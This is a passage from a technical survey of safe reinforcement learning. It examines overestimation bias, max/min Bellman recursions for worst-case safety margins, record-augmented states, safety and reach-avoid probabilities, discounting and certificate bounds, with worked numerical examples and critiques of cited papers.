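Later methods combine more estimates. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes several, including one that averages many Q-functions to reduce their errors and one that adjusts the number of Q-functions during training. Overestimation persists in newer systems. *QSIM* (2026) compared estimated with actual returns for QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, and found a substantial upward bias that accumulated from taking the maximum. Replacing the maximum with an average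 weighted by the similarity of actions reduced the error.

Recent theory also links the bias to slow learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a state with two actions and shows that overestimation arises even if the estimates start at their true values, and that it slows convergence. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors, and the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly. Lee cautions that these are upper bounds, so the positive errors themselves need not shrink more slowly in every run.

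### Why the bias is optimistic for safety

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) observes that errors in reward estimates are harmless as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, whereas underestimating a safety cost can produce an unsafe policy. The level of a safety value matters too, because learning methods such as those in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) use its sign to determine the safe set. Overestimating the value therefore enlarges that set.

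Take the earlier car, 5 metres from a wall and unable to stop in time. Suppose it has five possible actions, each with a true worst margin of −0.2, and that the estimates have independent errors uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The bias is 1/3, so the largest estimate averages about 0.13, a positive value for a car that is certain to crash. One estimate alone is positive with probability 30%, but the largest of the five is positive with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Adding more useless actions would make the car look safer still. The safety recursion also takes a minimum with the present margin, but that doesn't help here, because 5 is above every estimate. (When the present margin is close to the estimates, the minimum cuts off high errors but keeps low ones, so the overall bias can go either way.)

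The double estimator is biased downward, which is the cautious direction for a safety margin. In the car example all actions are equally bad, so its estimate is unbiased and averages exactly −0.2. Random error still makes the estimate positive in 30% of runs.

When an agent learns costs instead of margins, it looks for the minimum, and its estimates are too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the learned costs of two established methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the costs, which made actions that broke the safety limit look acceptable. Gao and colleagues reduced violations by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding a cost near them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation and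 poor compliance in another method, and replaced the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* computes such a bound by taking the mean of several estimates and adding a multiple of their standard deviation, but this rules out some policies.

Value estimates are especially likely to be wrong for actions missing from the training data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a value function on recorded driving, in which lower values are safer. Minimising over all actions would select unrealistically low estimates for unfamiliar ones, so the method fits a value close to the lowest that the recorded actions support.

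Checking the learned value afterwards can catch errors whatever their cause. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), a learned safety function marked areas around a central hazard as safe, but the version that passed formal verification excluded them. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the learned safe set as a candidate and raises the threshold from zero to a positive number δ. It sets δ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test samples to bound errors. With a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states with values above δ are unsafe.

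## Can a recursion compute the worst moment of a random trajectory?

To compute the highest reward or the lowest margin of a run, researchers have several times since 2006 replaced the plus sign in the additive Bellman equation with a maximum or a minimum. The resulting recursion is exact in deterministic systems. In random systems, a single number per state does not hold enough information, so the recursion must also keep track of the highest reward or lowest margin so far.

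### Replacing the plus sign

Veviurko and colleagues trace the idea to Quah and Quek (2006), who derived a learning rule for the highest reward of an episode but exchanged the expectation and the maximum in the derivation. Safety researchers arrived at similar recursions from control theory. The recursions of Fisac and colleagues (2019) and Hsu and colleagues (2021) apply to deterministic systems, where this exchange does not affect the result.

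*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* takes up the idea for drug discovery. A program builds molecules step by step, and a chemist cares about the best molecule it finds, not the total score of all of them. The paper defines the value of taking action a in state s as the expected highest reward, with later rewards discounted:

Q(s, a) = E[ max{ r₀, γr₁, γ²r₂, … } ]

From this definition it derives a Bellman equation with the maximum inside the expectation:

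Q(s, a) = E[ max{ r₀, γQ(s₁, a₁) } ]

One step of the derivation replaces everything after the next state and action with its average before taking the maximum. By Jensen's inequality, this can only lower the result. The convergence proof then uses an operator with the maximum outside the expectation, the same order as in the October 2026 safety operator of Rao and colleagues:

Q(s, a) = max{ r₀, γE[ Q(s₁, a₁) ] }

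This second exchange can lower the result again. The paper treats all three quantities as equal, but in a random system they can differ, as the values −1, 0.5 and 1 do in the four-state example.

The paper's learning rule follows its Bellman equation, because it takes the maximum of the reward and the value of one sampled next state, then averages these maxima over many samples. The proof therefore covers a different recursion from the one the program runs, though the same convergence argument works for both. Later accounts of the paper disagree. Veviurko and colleagues restate its operator with the maximum inside the expectation and say that the paper corrected Quah and Quek's exchange. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, say that it rediscovered the same algorithm. The paper's October 2020 version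 does not cite Quah and Quek.

Its first experiment, in which an agent crosses a grid with gold mines, could not have revealed the problem because every move is deterministic. Ordinary Q-learning found the path with the highest total, 27.5, while the new rule found one that totals 26.8 but includes the richest mine, worth 9. In the molecule task, the new rule raised the best predicted score against one HIV target from 9.05 to 9.20.

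### Convergence to the wrong number

Repeatedly applying a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any start, but that point need not be the quantity we want to calculate. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" is a contraction, and repeating it always leads to 2, even if we wanted to calculate something else.

To prove that a recursion computes a given quantity, we must also show that the quantity satisfies the recursion's equation. For discounted sums, this follows from the tower property. For the highest reward in a random system, this step fails because the average of max{r₀, best later reward} depends on how the best later reward is spread around r₀, not only on its average. The 2020 paper also proves, correctly, that its chosen policy has the highest fixed point of any stationary policy. But this result ranks policies by their fixed points, which may differ from their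 expected highest rewards.

With the maximum outside the expectation, the fixed point is the value for a player who, like the inspector, must choose one reward on the spot, but who wants it to be high. A chemist is better off than this player because every molecule stays on file and the chemist can choose at the end. The chemist's value is the expected highest reward, which the recursion underestimates.

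According to Nägele and colleagues, Cui and Yu (2023) showed that the replacement is guaranteed to give an optimal policy only in deterministic systems. For these systems, Cui and Yu proved convergence for a wider class of scores, those computed by updating a single running number with each new reward. Their main application was network routing, where a route's capacity equals that of its lowest-capacity link.

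### A choice that the recursion gets wrong

In the earlier counterexample of Veviurko and colleagues, every run first earns a reward of 6. The bold policy then earns 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the steady policy earns 9 or 7 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted.

| | Bold policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward | 12 or 0 | 9 or 7 |
| Highest reward of the run | 12 or 6 | 9 or 7 |
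| True expected highest reward | 9 | 8 |
| Average second reward | 6 | 8 |
| Recursion: larger of 6 and that average | 6 | 8 |

The bold policy is better than the steady policy by 1, but the recursion values it 2 lower. A run that earns 0 at the second step has already earned 6, so the 0 doesn't reduce its result. The recursion averages the 0 with the 12 before comparing the result with 6, so the 0 wrongly lowers the bold policy's value. The recursion is correct for the steady policy because both possible second rewards are above 6.

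Both forms of the recursion fail here in the same way. The first step always leads to the same state, so taking the maximum inside or outside the expectation gives the same result at that step. When the recursion reaches that step, it has already replaced the second reward with its average.

For rewards, the error understates the best moment, so an agent may miss an opportunity. For safety margins, it overstates the margin at the worst moment, as in the earlier version of this example, and so understates the danger. The same is true if we measure danger by the highest cost of a run. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the plain recursion can underestimate the expected maximum cost but never overestimate it.

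### Carrying the record forward

The repair gives each state a separate value for every record with which a run can arrive there. Veviurko and colleagues take this idea from Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani (2018), who studied running maxima in stochastic control. For safety margins it works as follows:

1. Replace the state s with an augmented state (s, m), where m is the lowest margin so far, including the present one. At the start, m = g(s₀).
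2. When the system moves to s₁, change the record to min{m, g(s₁)}. The next pair then depends only on the present pair and the action, so the augmented system is again an MDP.
3. Score each run by its final record, which is its worst margin.

Let Wₖ(s, m) be the highest expected final record with k moves left. With no moves left the record is final, so W₀(s, m) = m. For longer runs:

Wₖ₊₁(s, m) = max over a of E[ Wₖ(s₁, min{m, g(s₁)}) ]

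The minimum now compares two known numbers, since m is already known and g(s₁) is known once s₁ has occurred. The expectation averages only expected final records, so the tower property applies as it does to sums. More moves can never raise Wₖ, so it converges if the margins are bounded.

In the four-state example, a run starts with record 1 and still has it at the middle state, where the margin is 4. The record stays at 1 at the good end and falls to −3 at the bad end. With q = 1/2, the middle state with record 1 therefore has value ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, and so does the start. This is the true expected worst margin. With q = 1/10, the same calculation gives 0.6, which is also correct.

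A run that begins at the middle state starts with a record of 4. With q = 1/2, its expected worst margin is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−3) = 0.5. The middle state therefore has two correct values, −1 and 0.5, and a recursion that stores only one number for that state can't give both.

The same recursion can average any function of the final record if we set W₀ to that function. For instance, if W₀ is 1 for m ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the result is the highest probability of never failing. Suitable choices of W₀ also help to compute the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a maximum cost, which is the average of that cost over a stated worst fraction of cases.

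Veviurko and colleagues want a contraction for learning, so they include a discount factor. Their record y is the highest reward so far, and all rewards are non-negative. For a fixed policy, with r₁ as the reward for leaving s, they define

v(s, y) = E[ max{ y, r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, … } ]

After one step the record becomes y′ = max{y, r₁}/γ. Dividing by γ puts the record on the scale of the next step, at which r₂ counts in full. The recursion is

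v(s, y) = γE[ max{ y′, v(s₁, y′) } ]

The true value satisfies the recursion because factoring γ out of max{y, r₁, γr₂, …} gives γ max{y′, r₂, γr₃, …}, and the second maximum averages to v(s₁, y′) from s₁ on. The comparison with y′ doesn't change the true value, since v(s₁, y′) is already at least y′, but it rules out false solutions such as the function that is zero everywhere. The recursion is a contraction because averages and maxima don't increase the distance between two candidates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Setting y = 0 gives the expected highest reward.

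They tested this in a simulated maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. Their method learned to reach the goal, but the same algorithm without the record was highly inconsistent.

### What the record costs

The record adds a dimension to the problem. A system with n states and d different margins has up to n × d augmented states. The four-state example has 16, but only four can occur in a run from the start. For a robot with continuous position and speed, tracking 100 possible records makes the grid 100 times as large. Discounting adds more values because the record changes at every step, even if no new reward exceeds it. If γ = 0.99 and the highest possible reward is 10, a record of 1 takes 230 steps to grow past that reward, with a new value at each step.

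The best action also depends on past rewards. In Veviurko and colleagues' counterexample, the expected highest reward from the start is 9 under the bold policy and 8 under the steady one. If we calculate afresh from the second state, the values are 6 and 8, so the bold policy seems worse, but this calculation omits the 6 that the run has already earned. If the highest reward so far is y, with y at most 7, the expected highest reward is (12 + y)/2 under the bold policy and 8 under the steady one, so the bold policy is better whenever y exceeds 4. An agent that arrives with 6 should therefore be bold and one that arrives with nothing should be steady, but a policy that depends only on the state can't make both choices.

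Nägele and colleagues show what an agent can lose by ignoring its past rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal chances. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Its score is the lower of the two rewards. After a 1, the gamble is better because its average score is 0.7, compared with 0 for the certain reward. After a −1, the certain reward is better because it gives a score of −1, compared with an average of −1.1 for the gamble. An agent that follows this rule averages −0.15, compared with −0.2 for always gambling and −0.5 for always taking the 0.

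Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's method ends up with −0.5. Part of its loss compared with the best policy comes from the convention of counting the end of the run as a further reward of 0. This cancels the benefit of earning 1 and gives the gamble a value of −0.2. Without the convention, the method would value the gamble at 0.7, choose it, and lose only 0.05.

If we read these rewards as safety margins, the example also shows a limit of the repair. Half of the runs fail at the first moment, whatever the agent does. In the other half, taking the 0 never leads to failure, while the gamble fails one time in ten. The policy with the highest expected worst margin still gambles. Keeping the record corrects the calculation, but the agent still maximises an average, so good runs can offset failures. A low record can also remove the incentive for further care. For example, a drone that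 has already scraped one tree loses nothing under this score by scraping another equally hard.

### Other scores that are not sums

Nägele and colleagues extend the method to other scores by turning each one into a sum. At every step, the agent receives the amount by which the latest reward changes the score of the run so far. These changes add up to the final score. In the four-state example, the agent receives 1 at the start, 0 at the middle state, and then 0 at the good end or −4 at the bad end. The total, 1 or −3, is the worst margin of the run.

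The agent has to remember enough of the past to calculate each change. In the table, r is the latest reward and h is the remembered number. For the highest and lowest reward, the agent receives the first reward itself, and the formulas apply to every later reward.

| Score of a run | What to remember | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Highest so far, h | max{0, r − h} |
| Lowest reward | Lowest so far, h | min{0, r − h} |
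| Product of the rewards | Product so far, h | rh − h |
| Average reward | Sum and number of rewards | Change in the average |
| Average divided by standard deviation | Average, average square and number of rewards | Change in the ratio |

Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected score in the original problem and in the new one. The new problem is an ordinary MDP, so unmodified standard algorithms can solve it, whether or not the dynamics are random. The agent could remember its entire history, which would let the method handle any score, but the memory would grow with the length of the run. The method is practical when the agent needs to remember only a few numbers. Cui and Yu's class allows only one number, which must be the score itself.

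In one experiment, which simulated a lunar lander in random wind, agents penalised for their top speed balanced low speed and a good landing better than agents penalised for the square of their speed at every step. A second experiment traded in 11 stock indices and maximised the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The exact method reached 13.33 on the training years, against 10.51 for an established approximation. On the test years the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Optimising the exact score did not help when the future differed from the training data, and a worst margin calculated from an inaccurate model would have the same weakness.

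Learning can also be slow. In a related set of problems with many hundreds of steps per run, Nägele and colleagues saw little progress at first, possibly because the agents received zero reward at almost every step. An agent that learns from its lowest margin faces a similar difficulty, because after the first step its reward is nonzero only when the margin reaches a new low.

### A highest cost and a total cost together

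A delivery robot may want to avoid its most dangerous passage first and save time second. Zhang and colleagues study such problems with random transitions. Their record λ is the highest cost of any step so far, and c is the cost of the next step:

J(s, λ) = min over a of E[ J(s₁, max{λ, c}) ]

At the goal, J(s, λ) = λ. The equation is correct, but a step whose cost does not exceed the record λ leaves the objective unchanged, so the robot may go round in circles and never reach the goal.

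Suppose a robot can wait at a cost of 1 per step or reach its goal through a doorway at a cost of 5. Reaching the goal gives a maximum cost of max{λ, 5}, and waiting forever gives max{λ, 1}. Both functions satisfy the equation. Zhang and colleagues argue that their recursion has a unique fixed point because it is monotone and its values remain bounded, but this example meets both conditions and has two fixed points. The right quantity satisfies the equation but is not its only solution, which is a different problem from a contraction whose unique solution is the wrong quantity.

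Zhang and colleagues address this with a deadline. They add a counter of the remaining steps to the state and give the robot a large penalty if it has not reached the goal when the counter runs out. In a grid test, the robot could pass through a gateway with a cost of 90 or one with a cost of 30, while other cells had a cost of 20. In the run they show, it took the lower-cost gateway and reached the goal.

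The deadline was 200 steps and the penalty 1,000,000, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing the deadline adds about 100 to the expected cost, more than the worst gateway does. This makes arrival a high priority, but a finite penalty can't ensure that the robot completes its mission almost surely, which is what Zhang and colleagues require. On every move, the robot has at least a 10% chance of slipping into each neighbouring cell, so under any policy some runs will wander for 200 steps.

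To include the total cost, the method first finds the actions whose expected maximum cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, and then chooses the one with the lowest expected total cost. The second calculation also needs the record, because the set of actions found in the first depends on it.

### Two objectives in a deterministic system

Some safety problems need memory even without randomness. If a robot has to visit one target on its left and another on its right, a fixed rule that looks only at its position will always send it the same way from the middle. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) studies this task and a second one, in which the robot must reach a goal and avoid failure both before and after reaching it. The paper assumes deterministic dynamics and adds a running best or worst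 value for each objective to the state.

Their solution builds on the recursion of Hsu and colleagues for reaching a goal without failing on the way:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

Here r(s) is positive when s is a goal state, and f(s, a) is again the next state. V(s) is the larger of the present state's goal value and the best value the robot can get by continuing, but it can't exceed the present margin. V does not depend on what happens after the goal is reached, so it is positive even for a pilot who reaches the right airspace in an unrecoverable dive.

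Sharpless and colleagues correct this in two stages. They first calculate the best worst margin the robot can still secure from each state. They then use the smaller of r(s) and this margin as the goal value in Hsu and colleagues' recursion, so that a goal reached in an unrecoverable dive has a negative value. For two targets, they cap the value of reaching one target at the best value the robot can still achieve for the other from there. These recursions give the exact value without the extra dimensions, although the policy still needs its memory.

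This shortcut depends on the deterministic dynamics. Suppose a robot reaches a first target worth 5, and the second is then worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The lower of the two targets' values is 5 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, so its average is 2.5. The shortcut instead averages 10 and 0 first, then takes the lower of that average and the first target's value. Both are 5, so it gives 5.

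The learning algorithm of Sharpless and colleagues nevertheless uses policies that choose actions at random. At each step it takes the minimum and maximum for each possible action and then averages the results, which they describe as an approximation. The randomness is used for exploration and gradually decreases during training, so the approximation should improve. They also tested the algorithm with random dynamics by adding noise to the speeds of a simulated running robot. In the task with one goal, it outperformed the best alternative by 8% to 22% up to moderate noise, but at the highest noise level all methods did equally badly. In the task with two targets, it led by more than 15% at moderate noise and by more than 30% at the other levels. The comparison shows the best of only three training runs, which tends to overstate performance when results are noisy. Sharpless and colleagues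 say that guarantees for random dynamics need further work, because expectations and extrema do not commute.

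## When can the probability of staying safe be computed exactly?

Taking the expectation and the minimum in either order gives the same result when each state scores 1 if safe and 0 if failed. The average of a run's lowest score is then the probability that the run never fails. A recursion with one number per state can compute this probability exactly, without recording past margins.

### Replacing the margin with an indicator

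Let K be the set of safe states, those with g(s) ≥ 0. The indicator 1_K(s) is 1 if s is in K and 0 otherwise. For any number x between 0 and 1,

min{1_K(s), x} = 1_K(s) · x

If s is safe, both sides equal x. If s is a failure, both equal 0. The right-hand side is a constant times x, so for a random X between 0 and 1 the expectation passes through:

E[min{1_K(s), X}] = 1_K(s) · E[X] = min{1_K(s), E[X]}

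This fits the earlier condition that the gap is zero if the future value always lies on one side of the present one. A present score of 0 or 1 is at one end of the range, so future probabilities can't lie on both sides of it. Margins can fail this condition, since a present margin of 4 can lie between possible future margins of 6 and −3.

The lowest indicator of a run is also the product of all its indicators, since a single zero makes the product zero. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, credit this product form to Abate and colleagues (2008) and derive a recursion from it. Let pₖ(s) be the highest probability of being safe now and at each of the next k moments. Then p₀(s) = 1_K(s), and

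pₖ₊₁(s) = 1_K(s) · max over a of E[pₖ(s₁)]

To see why, we first fix a policy. If s is a failure, the probability of staying safe is 0. If s is safe, the tower property gives this probability as the average, over the next state s₁, of the probability of staying safe from s₁ on. By the Markov property, the probability being averaged depends only on s₁ and the time left. The right-hand side is affine and increasing in the continuation value, so we can maximize over actions as in the additive Bellman equation. The best action may depend on the time left.

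The augmented state from the previous section therefore shrinks. The record of the past is now either 1 or 0, and a run with record 0 has value 0 whatever happens next, so we only need to store the value for record 1.

In the four-state example, the good end has value 1 and the bad end 0. The middle state has value (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q, and so does the start. The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.5 for q = 1/2 and 0.9 for q = 1/10. The margin recursion with the minimum outside the expectation gave 1 in both cases.

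As more moments are added, pₖ never increases, so it converges. With finitely many states and actions, the limit is the highest probability of never failing. In many systems this limit is zero. A machine with a 1% risk of failure at every step survives 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and eventually fails with probability 1. For such a machine, the probability of staying safe is useful only over a stated time horizon.

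The same number can also be computed from an ordinary sum of costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assigns a cost of 1 to entering an unsafe state and ends the run there. The undiscounted total is 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failure. If the run continued after a failure, the total would count unsafe moments and could exceed 1.

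### Reaching a goal as well

A delivery robot can stay safe by never leaving its bay, but to make a delivery it must also reach a goal. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that a run enters a goal set G before it fails. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014), in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*, write it as the expected value of a sum over the possible arrival times. The term for time j is 1 if the run is in G at time j and was safe but outside G at every earlier time, and 0 otherwise. Only the first arrival can meet this condition, so the sum for each run is 0 or 1.

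Summers and Lygeros (2010) turned this sum into a recursion. Let Rₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching G safely within k steps, with G inside K. Then R₀(s) = 1_G(s), and

Rₖ₊₁(s) = 1_G(s) + 1_K∖G(s) · max over a of E[Rₖ(s₁)]

K∖G is the set of safe states outside the goal. The value is 1 in the goal, 0 in a failure state, and the best expected value at the next step elsewhere. Replacing both margins in Hsu and colleagues' recursion with indicators gives the same formula. If the goal in the four-state example is the good end, the reach-avoid probability is again 1 − q.

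### What the indicator leaves out

If the bad end had a margin of −300 instead of −3, the safety probability would still be 0.9 for q = 1/10. An agent that maximises this probability prefers a 1% chance of a fatal crash to a 2% chance of a scratch. The indicator also does not measure how close a safe state is to failure, so a car one centimetre from a wall scores the same as one on an empty road. But changing the units of the positive margins, which earlier raised the expected worst margin from −1 to 3.5, does not affect the probability.

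In Nägele and colleagues' example, the policy that maximizes the expected worst margin gambles after a first margin of 1, while the policy that maximizes the probability of staying safe takes the certain margin of 0. After a first margin of −1, the run has already failed, so the recursion does not rule out the gamble, even though it could lead to −2.

### The effect of a discount factor

Without a time horizon, a fixed policy's safety probability satisfies p(s) = 1_K(s) · E[p(s₁)], but so does the function that is zero everywhere. Learning methods therefore add a discount factor to get a contraction, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes for the margin recursion. Multiplying the continuation by γ alone would leave zero as the only solution. A common remedy adds 1 − γ at every safe state:

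d(s) = 1_K(s) · (1 − γ + γE[d(s₁)])

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) gives d an exact meaning. Suppose that each run stops after every step with probability 1 − γ, independently of the system. Then d(s) is the probability that no failure occurs before the run stops. A run that would first fail at time T is still going at that time with probability γᵀ, so

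d(s) = 1 − E[γᵀ]

where γᵀ counts as 0 for runs that never fail. The discounted value is therefore never below the true safety probability. In the four-state example T is 2, so the value is 1 − γ²q. With γ = 0.9, this gives about 0.60 instead of 0.5, and 0.92 instead of 0.9.

For a goal, the usual discounted recursion multiplies the continuation by γ and still assigns the value 1 on arrival. Its value D(s) is the average of γᵀ, where T is now the arrival time and unsuccessful runs count as 0. D never exceeds the reach-avoid probability, so the error is now on the cautious side. The table shows both errors for an event that is certain to occur after exactly 100 steps.

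| Discount factor | Reported safety if failure is certain (true value 0) | Reported success if safe arrival is certain (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a low discounted failure value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is distant. However, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted arrival values are positive at the same states. Likewise, the discounted failure value is zero exactly where failure has probability zero. Exact discounting therefore preserves the set of almost surely safe states, but not a set such as the states that are at least 95% safe.

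The discount factors used in practice can be far from 1. Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety discount over 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the safe-learning methods they compared with their own. For a hopping robot, they chose 0.6, with a risk threshold of 0.3. A fall that is certain to happen in three steps then has a discounted risk of 0.6³, or about 0.22, which is below the threshold. The risk first exceeds the threshold two steps before the fall, when it reaches 0.36.

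A fixed horizon avoids the problem. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards over a bounded number of steps, so the value is well defined without a discount. It keeps discounting as an option because earlier rewards for reaching a goal can make learning easier.

### Learning a failure probability

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the failure probability to decide what an agent should learn at each state. Their reachability estimation function φ is the expected maximum, over a run, of an indicator that is 1 in failure states. With F as the set of failure states, it satisfies

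φ(s) = max{ 1_F(s), E[φ(s₁)] }

The maximum is correctly placed outside the expectation here because the indicator is always 0 or 1, a fact used in the proof by Ganai and colleagues. This order would be wrong for costs of different sizes.

Their method, RESPO, weights expected reward by 1 − φ and expected discounted cost by φ. An agent that will probably fail therefore concentrates on limiting the damage, so the objective accounts for severity, which φ does not measure. Where safety is achievable, a further penalty pushes the cost towards zero.

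The learned function differs from the lowest possible failure probability in two ways. The training rule multiplies the continuation by γ, which understates the risk of distant failures. Also, the intended φ is the failure probability of the policy with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the policy that fails least often. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of runs at a cost of 100, and another fails in 50% of runs at a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the second policy has the lower expected cost, 0.5 rather than 10, so φ would be 0.5 although a failure probability of 0.1 is possible. The two criteria agree on whether failure is avoidable, because the expected cost is zero exactly when the probability of failure is zero.

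Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, including steering a robot to buttons among moving obstacles and flying a drone in a circle. In a task with a running robot, RESPO earned the highest reward of the safety methods with no violations. In the button task, an earlier method designed for deterministic systems earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. These comparisons measure reward and cost, so they don't test whether the learned φ matches the actual frequency of failure.

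RESPO also has to update φ more slowly than the policy. When Ganai and colleagues sped up the updates to φ, it converged to the risk of the current, still imperfect policy, and the agent became too cautious to earn much reward.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

A reach-avoid probability certificate is a function that gives, for each state, a lower bound on the policy's reach-avoid probability from there. A value of 0.8 means that the policy succeeds from that state with probability at least 0.8. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use such certificates to train agents that minimise cost while succeeding with at least a chosen probability.

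The discounted value D is already a certificate. If the true probability is above a required level, some γ close enough to 1 also brings D above that level. But D gives a learner no feedback until it reaches the goal. Pan and colleagues therefore use a different operator. With its signs reversed and its values rescaled to match the convention here, its fixed point satisfies

U(s) = min{ c(s), max{ t(s), γE[U(s₁)] } }

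The function c is −1 in failure states and 1 elsewhere. The function t is 1 in the goal and negative elsewhere, and the designer can make it increase as the system approaches the goal. The operator is a contraction. Pan and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid probability is at least U(s) wherever U(s) is positive, but this gives no guarantee where U(s) is zero or negative.

The bound holds because a positive U outside the goal must equal γE[U(s₁)]. Replacing any negative next values with zero can only raise this average, and doing so gives the recursion for D. So a positive U is at most D, which is at most the true probability.

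The negative value of failure states makes U more cautious than D. The program also differs from the theorem, because its training rule takes the minimum and maximum for each sampled next state and then averages the results, while the theorem averages first. The argument above still works for the program's order, which gives a tighter bound. The table applies all these calculations to the four-state example, with the good end as the goal, γ = 0.9 and t = −0.1 outside the goal.

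| Value at the start | q = 1/10 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reach-avoid probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Discounted value D | 0.729 | 0.405 |
| U, minimum and maximum outside the expectation | 0.648 | 0 |
| U, minimum and maximum inside the expectation | 0.72 | 0.36 |

As γ approaches 1, the theorem's version reaches only 0.8 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second, although half of the runs in the second case succeed.

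To offset the discounting, Pan and colleagues divide U by what they call the compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs. They present the result as an estimate, not a certificate. With exact values, it would still be a lower bound on the true probability, since D is that probability times the compensation factor. In practice, the program learns the factor from successful runs, and if the learned factor is too small, the estimate can exceed the true probability.

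Pan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999 and a required probability of 0.5. Two of their simulated tasks, a hopping robot and a running robot, had 10% random noise in the actions, while the others were deterministic. With equal training and the compensation factor in both versions, the new operator reached the goal far more often than the plain discounted recursion:

| Task | Plain recursion | New operator |
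|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, noisy | 32% | 94% |
| Running robot, noisy | 44% | 80% |
| Driving to a point | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

Its average cost was also lower than RESPO's, at 43 against 73 for the hopping robot and 43 against 82 for the running robot. Raising the required probability above 0.7 for the hopping robot increased costs sharply but barely improved the success rate. These success rates are observed frequencies, so they measure how the trained agents performed but don't show whether their learned certificates were valid or how tight they were.

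### What remains after approximation

The recursions are exact for finite systems with known probabilities. Haesaert and colleagues note that an exact solution is seldom possible for continuous states. Dividing the states into a grid gives an approximation with a strict error bound, but the grid grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Haesaert and colleagues instead estimate the recursion at randomly chosen states and fit a function to the results, which lets them bound the probability that the error exceeds a stated size.

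With a neural network, the certificate theorem still applies to the exact fixed point, but the network only approximates it. Suppose a learned function misses its discounted equation by at most ε at every state, and let e be its largest distance from the true solution. One application of the equation shrinks that distance to at most γe, so e ≤ ε + γe, which gives

e ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the error is 1, which is the whole range of a probability. Over a fixed horizon of 100 steps without discounting, errors of 0.001 per step add up to at most 0.1. Both bounds require the error per step to be at most ε at every state, whereas training reduces the average squared error at the states in the data.

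The convergence theorems don't close this gap. Ganai and colleagues assume finitely many states and networks flexible enough to reach the best possible fit. Pan and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for their substitute objective, and their algorithm does not enforce the success requirement at every update.

An approximation can still provide a guarantee if its error has a known direction. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that guaranteeing safety requires overestimating the value function for failure, while guaranteeing that a goal is reached requires underestimating the value function for success. The direction also matters in the linear programme for the highest safety probability, which Schmid and Lygeros use as another way to solve the recursion. Every function that satisfies its constraints is at or above that probability, so stopping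 early can overstate safety.

When the task is to reach a goal, a bounded function v is a valid certificate if it is at most 1 in the goal, at most 0 in failure states and at most γE[v(s₁)] everywhere else. The function may come from a network, but these inequalities must be verified at every state. Supermartingale bounds on the same probability also require verification at every state.

Without such a check, one can still test the trained policy directly. If 300 independent runs of a fixed length all stay safe, the failure probability over that length is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy with a 1% risk would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This result applies only to the starting conditions and transition probabilities used in the test, so a guarantee for an uncertain model must also cover the worst case among the models that remain possible.

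## When must random noise be treated as an adversary?

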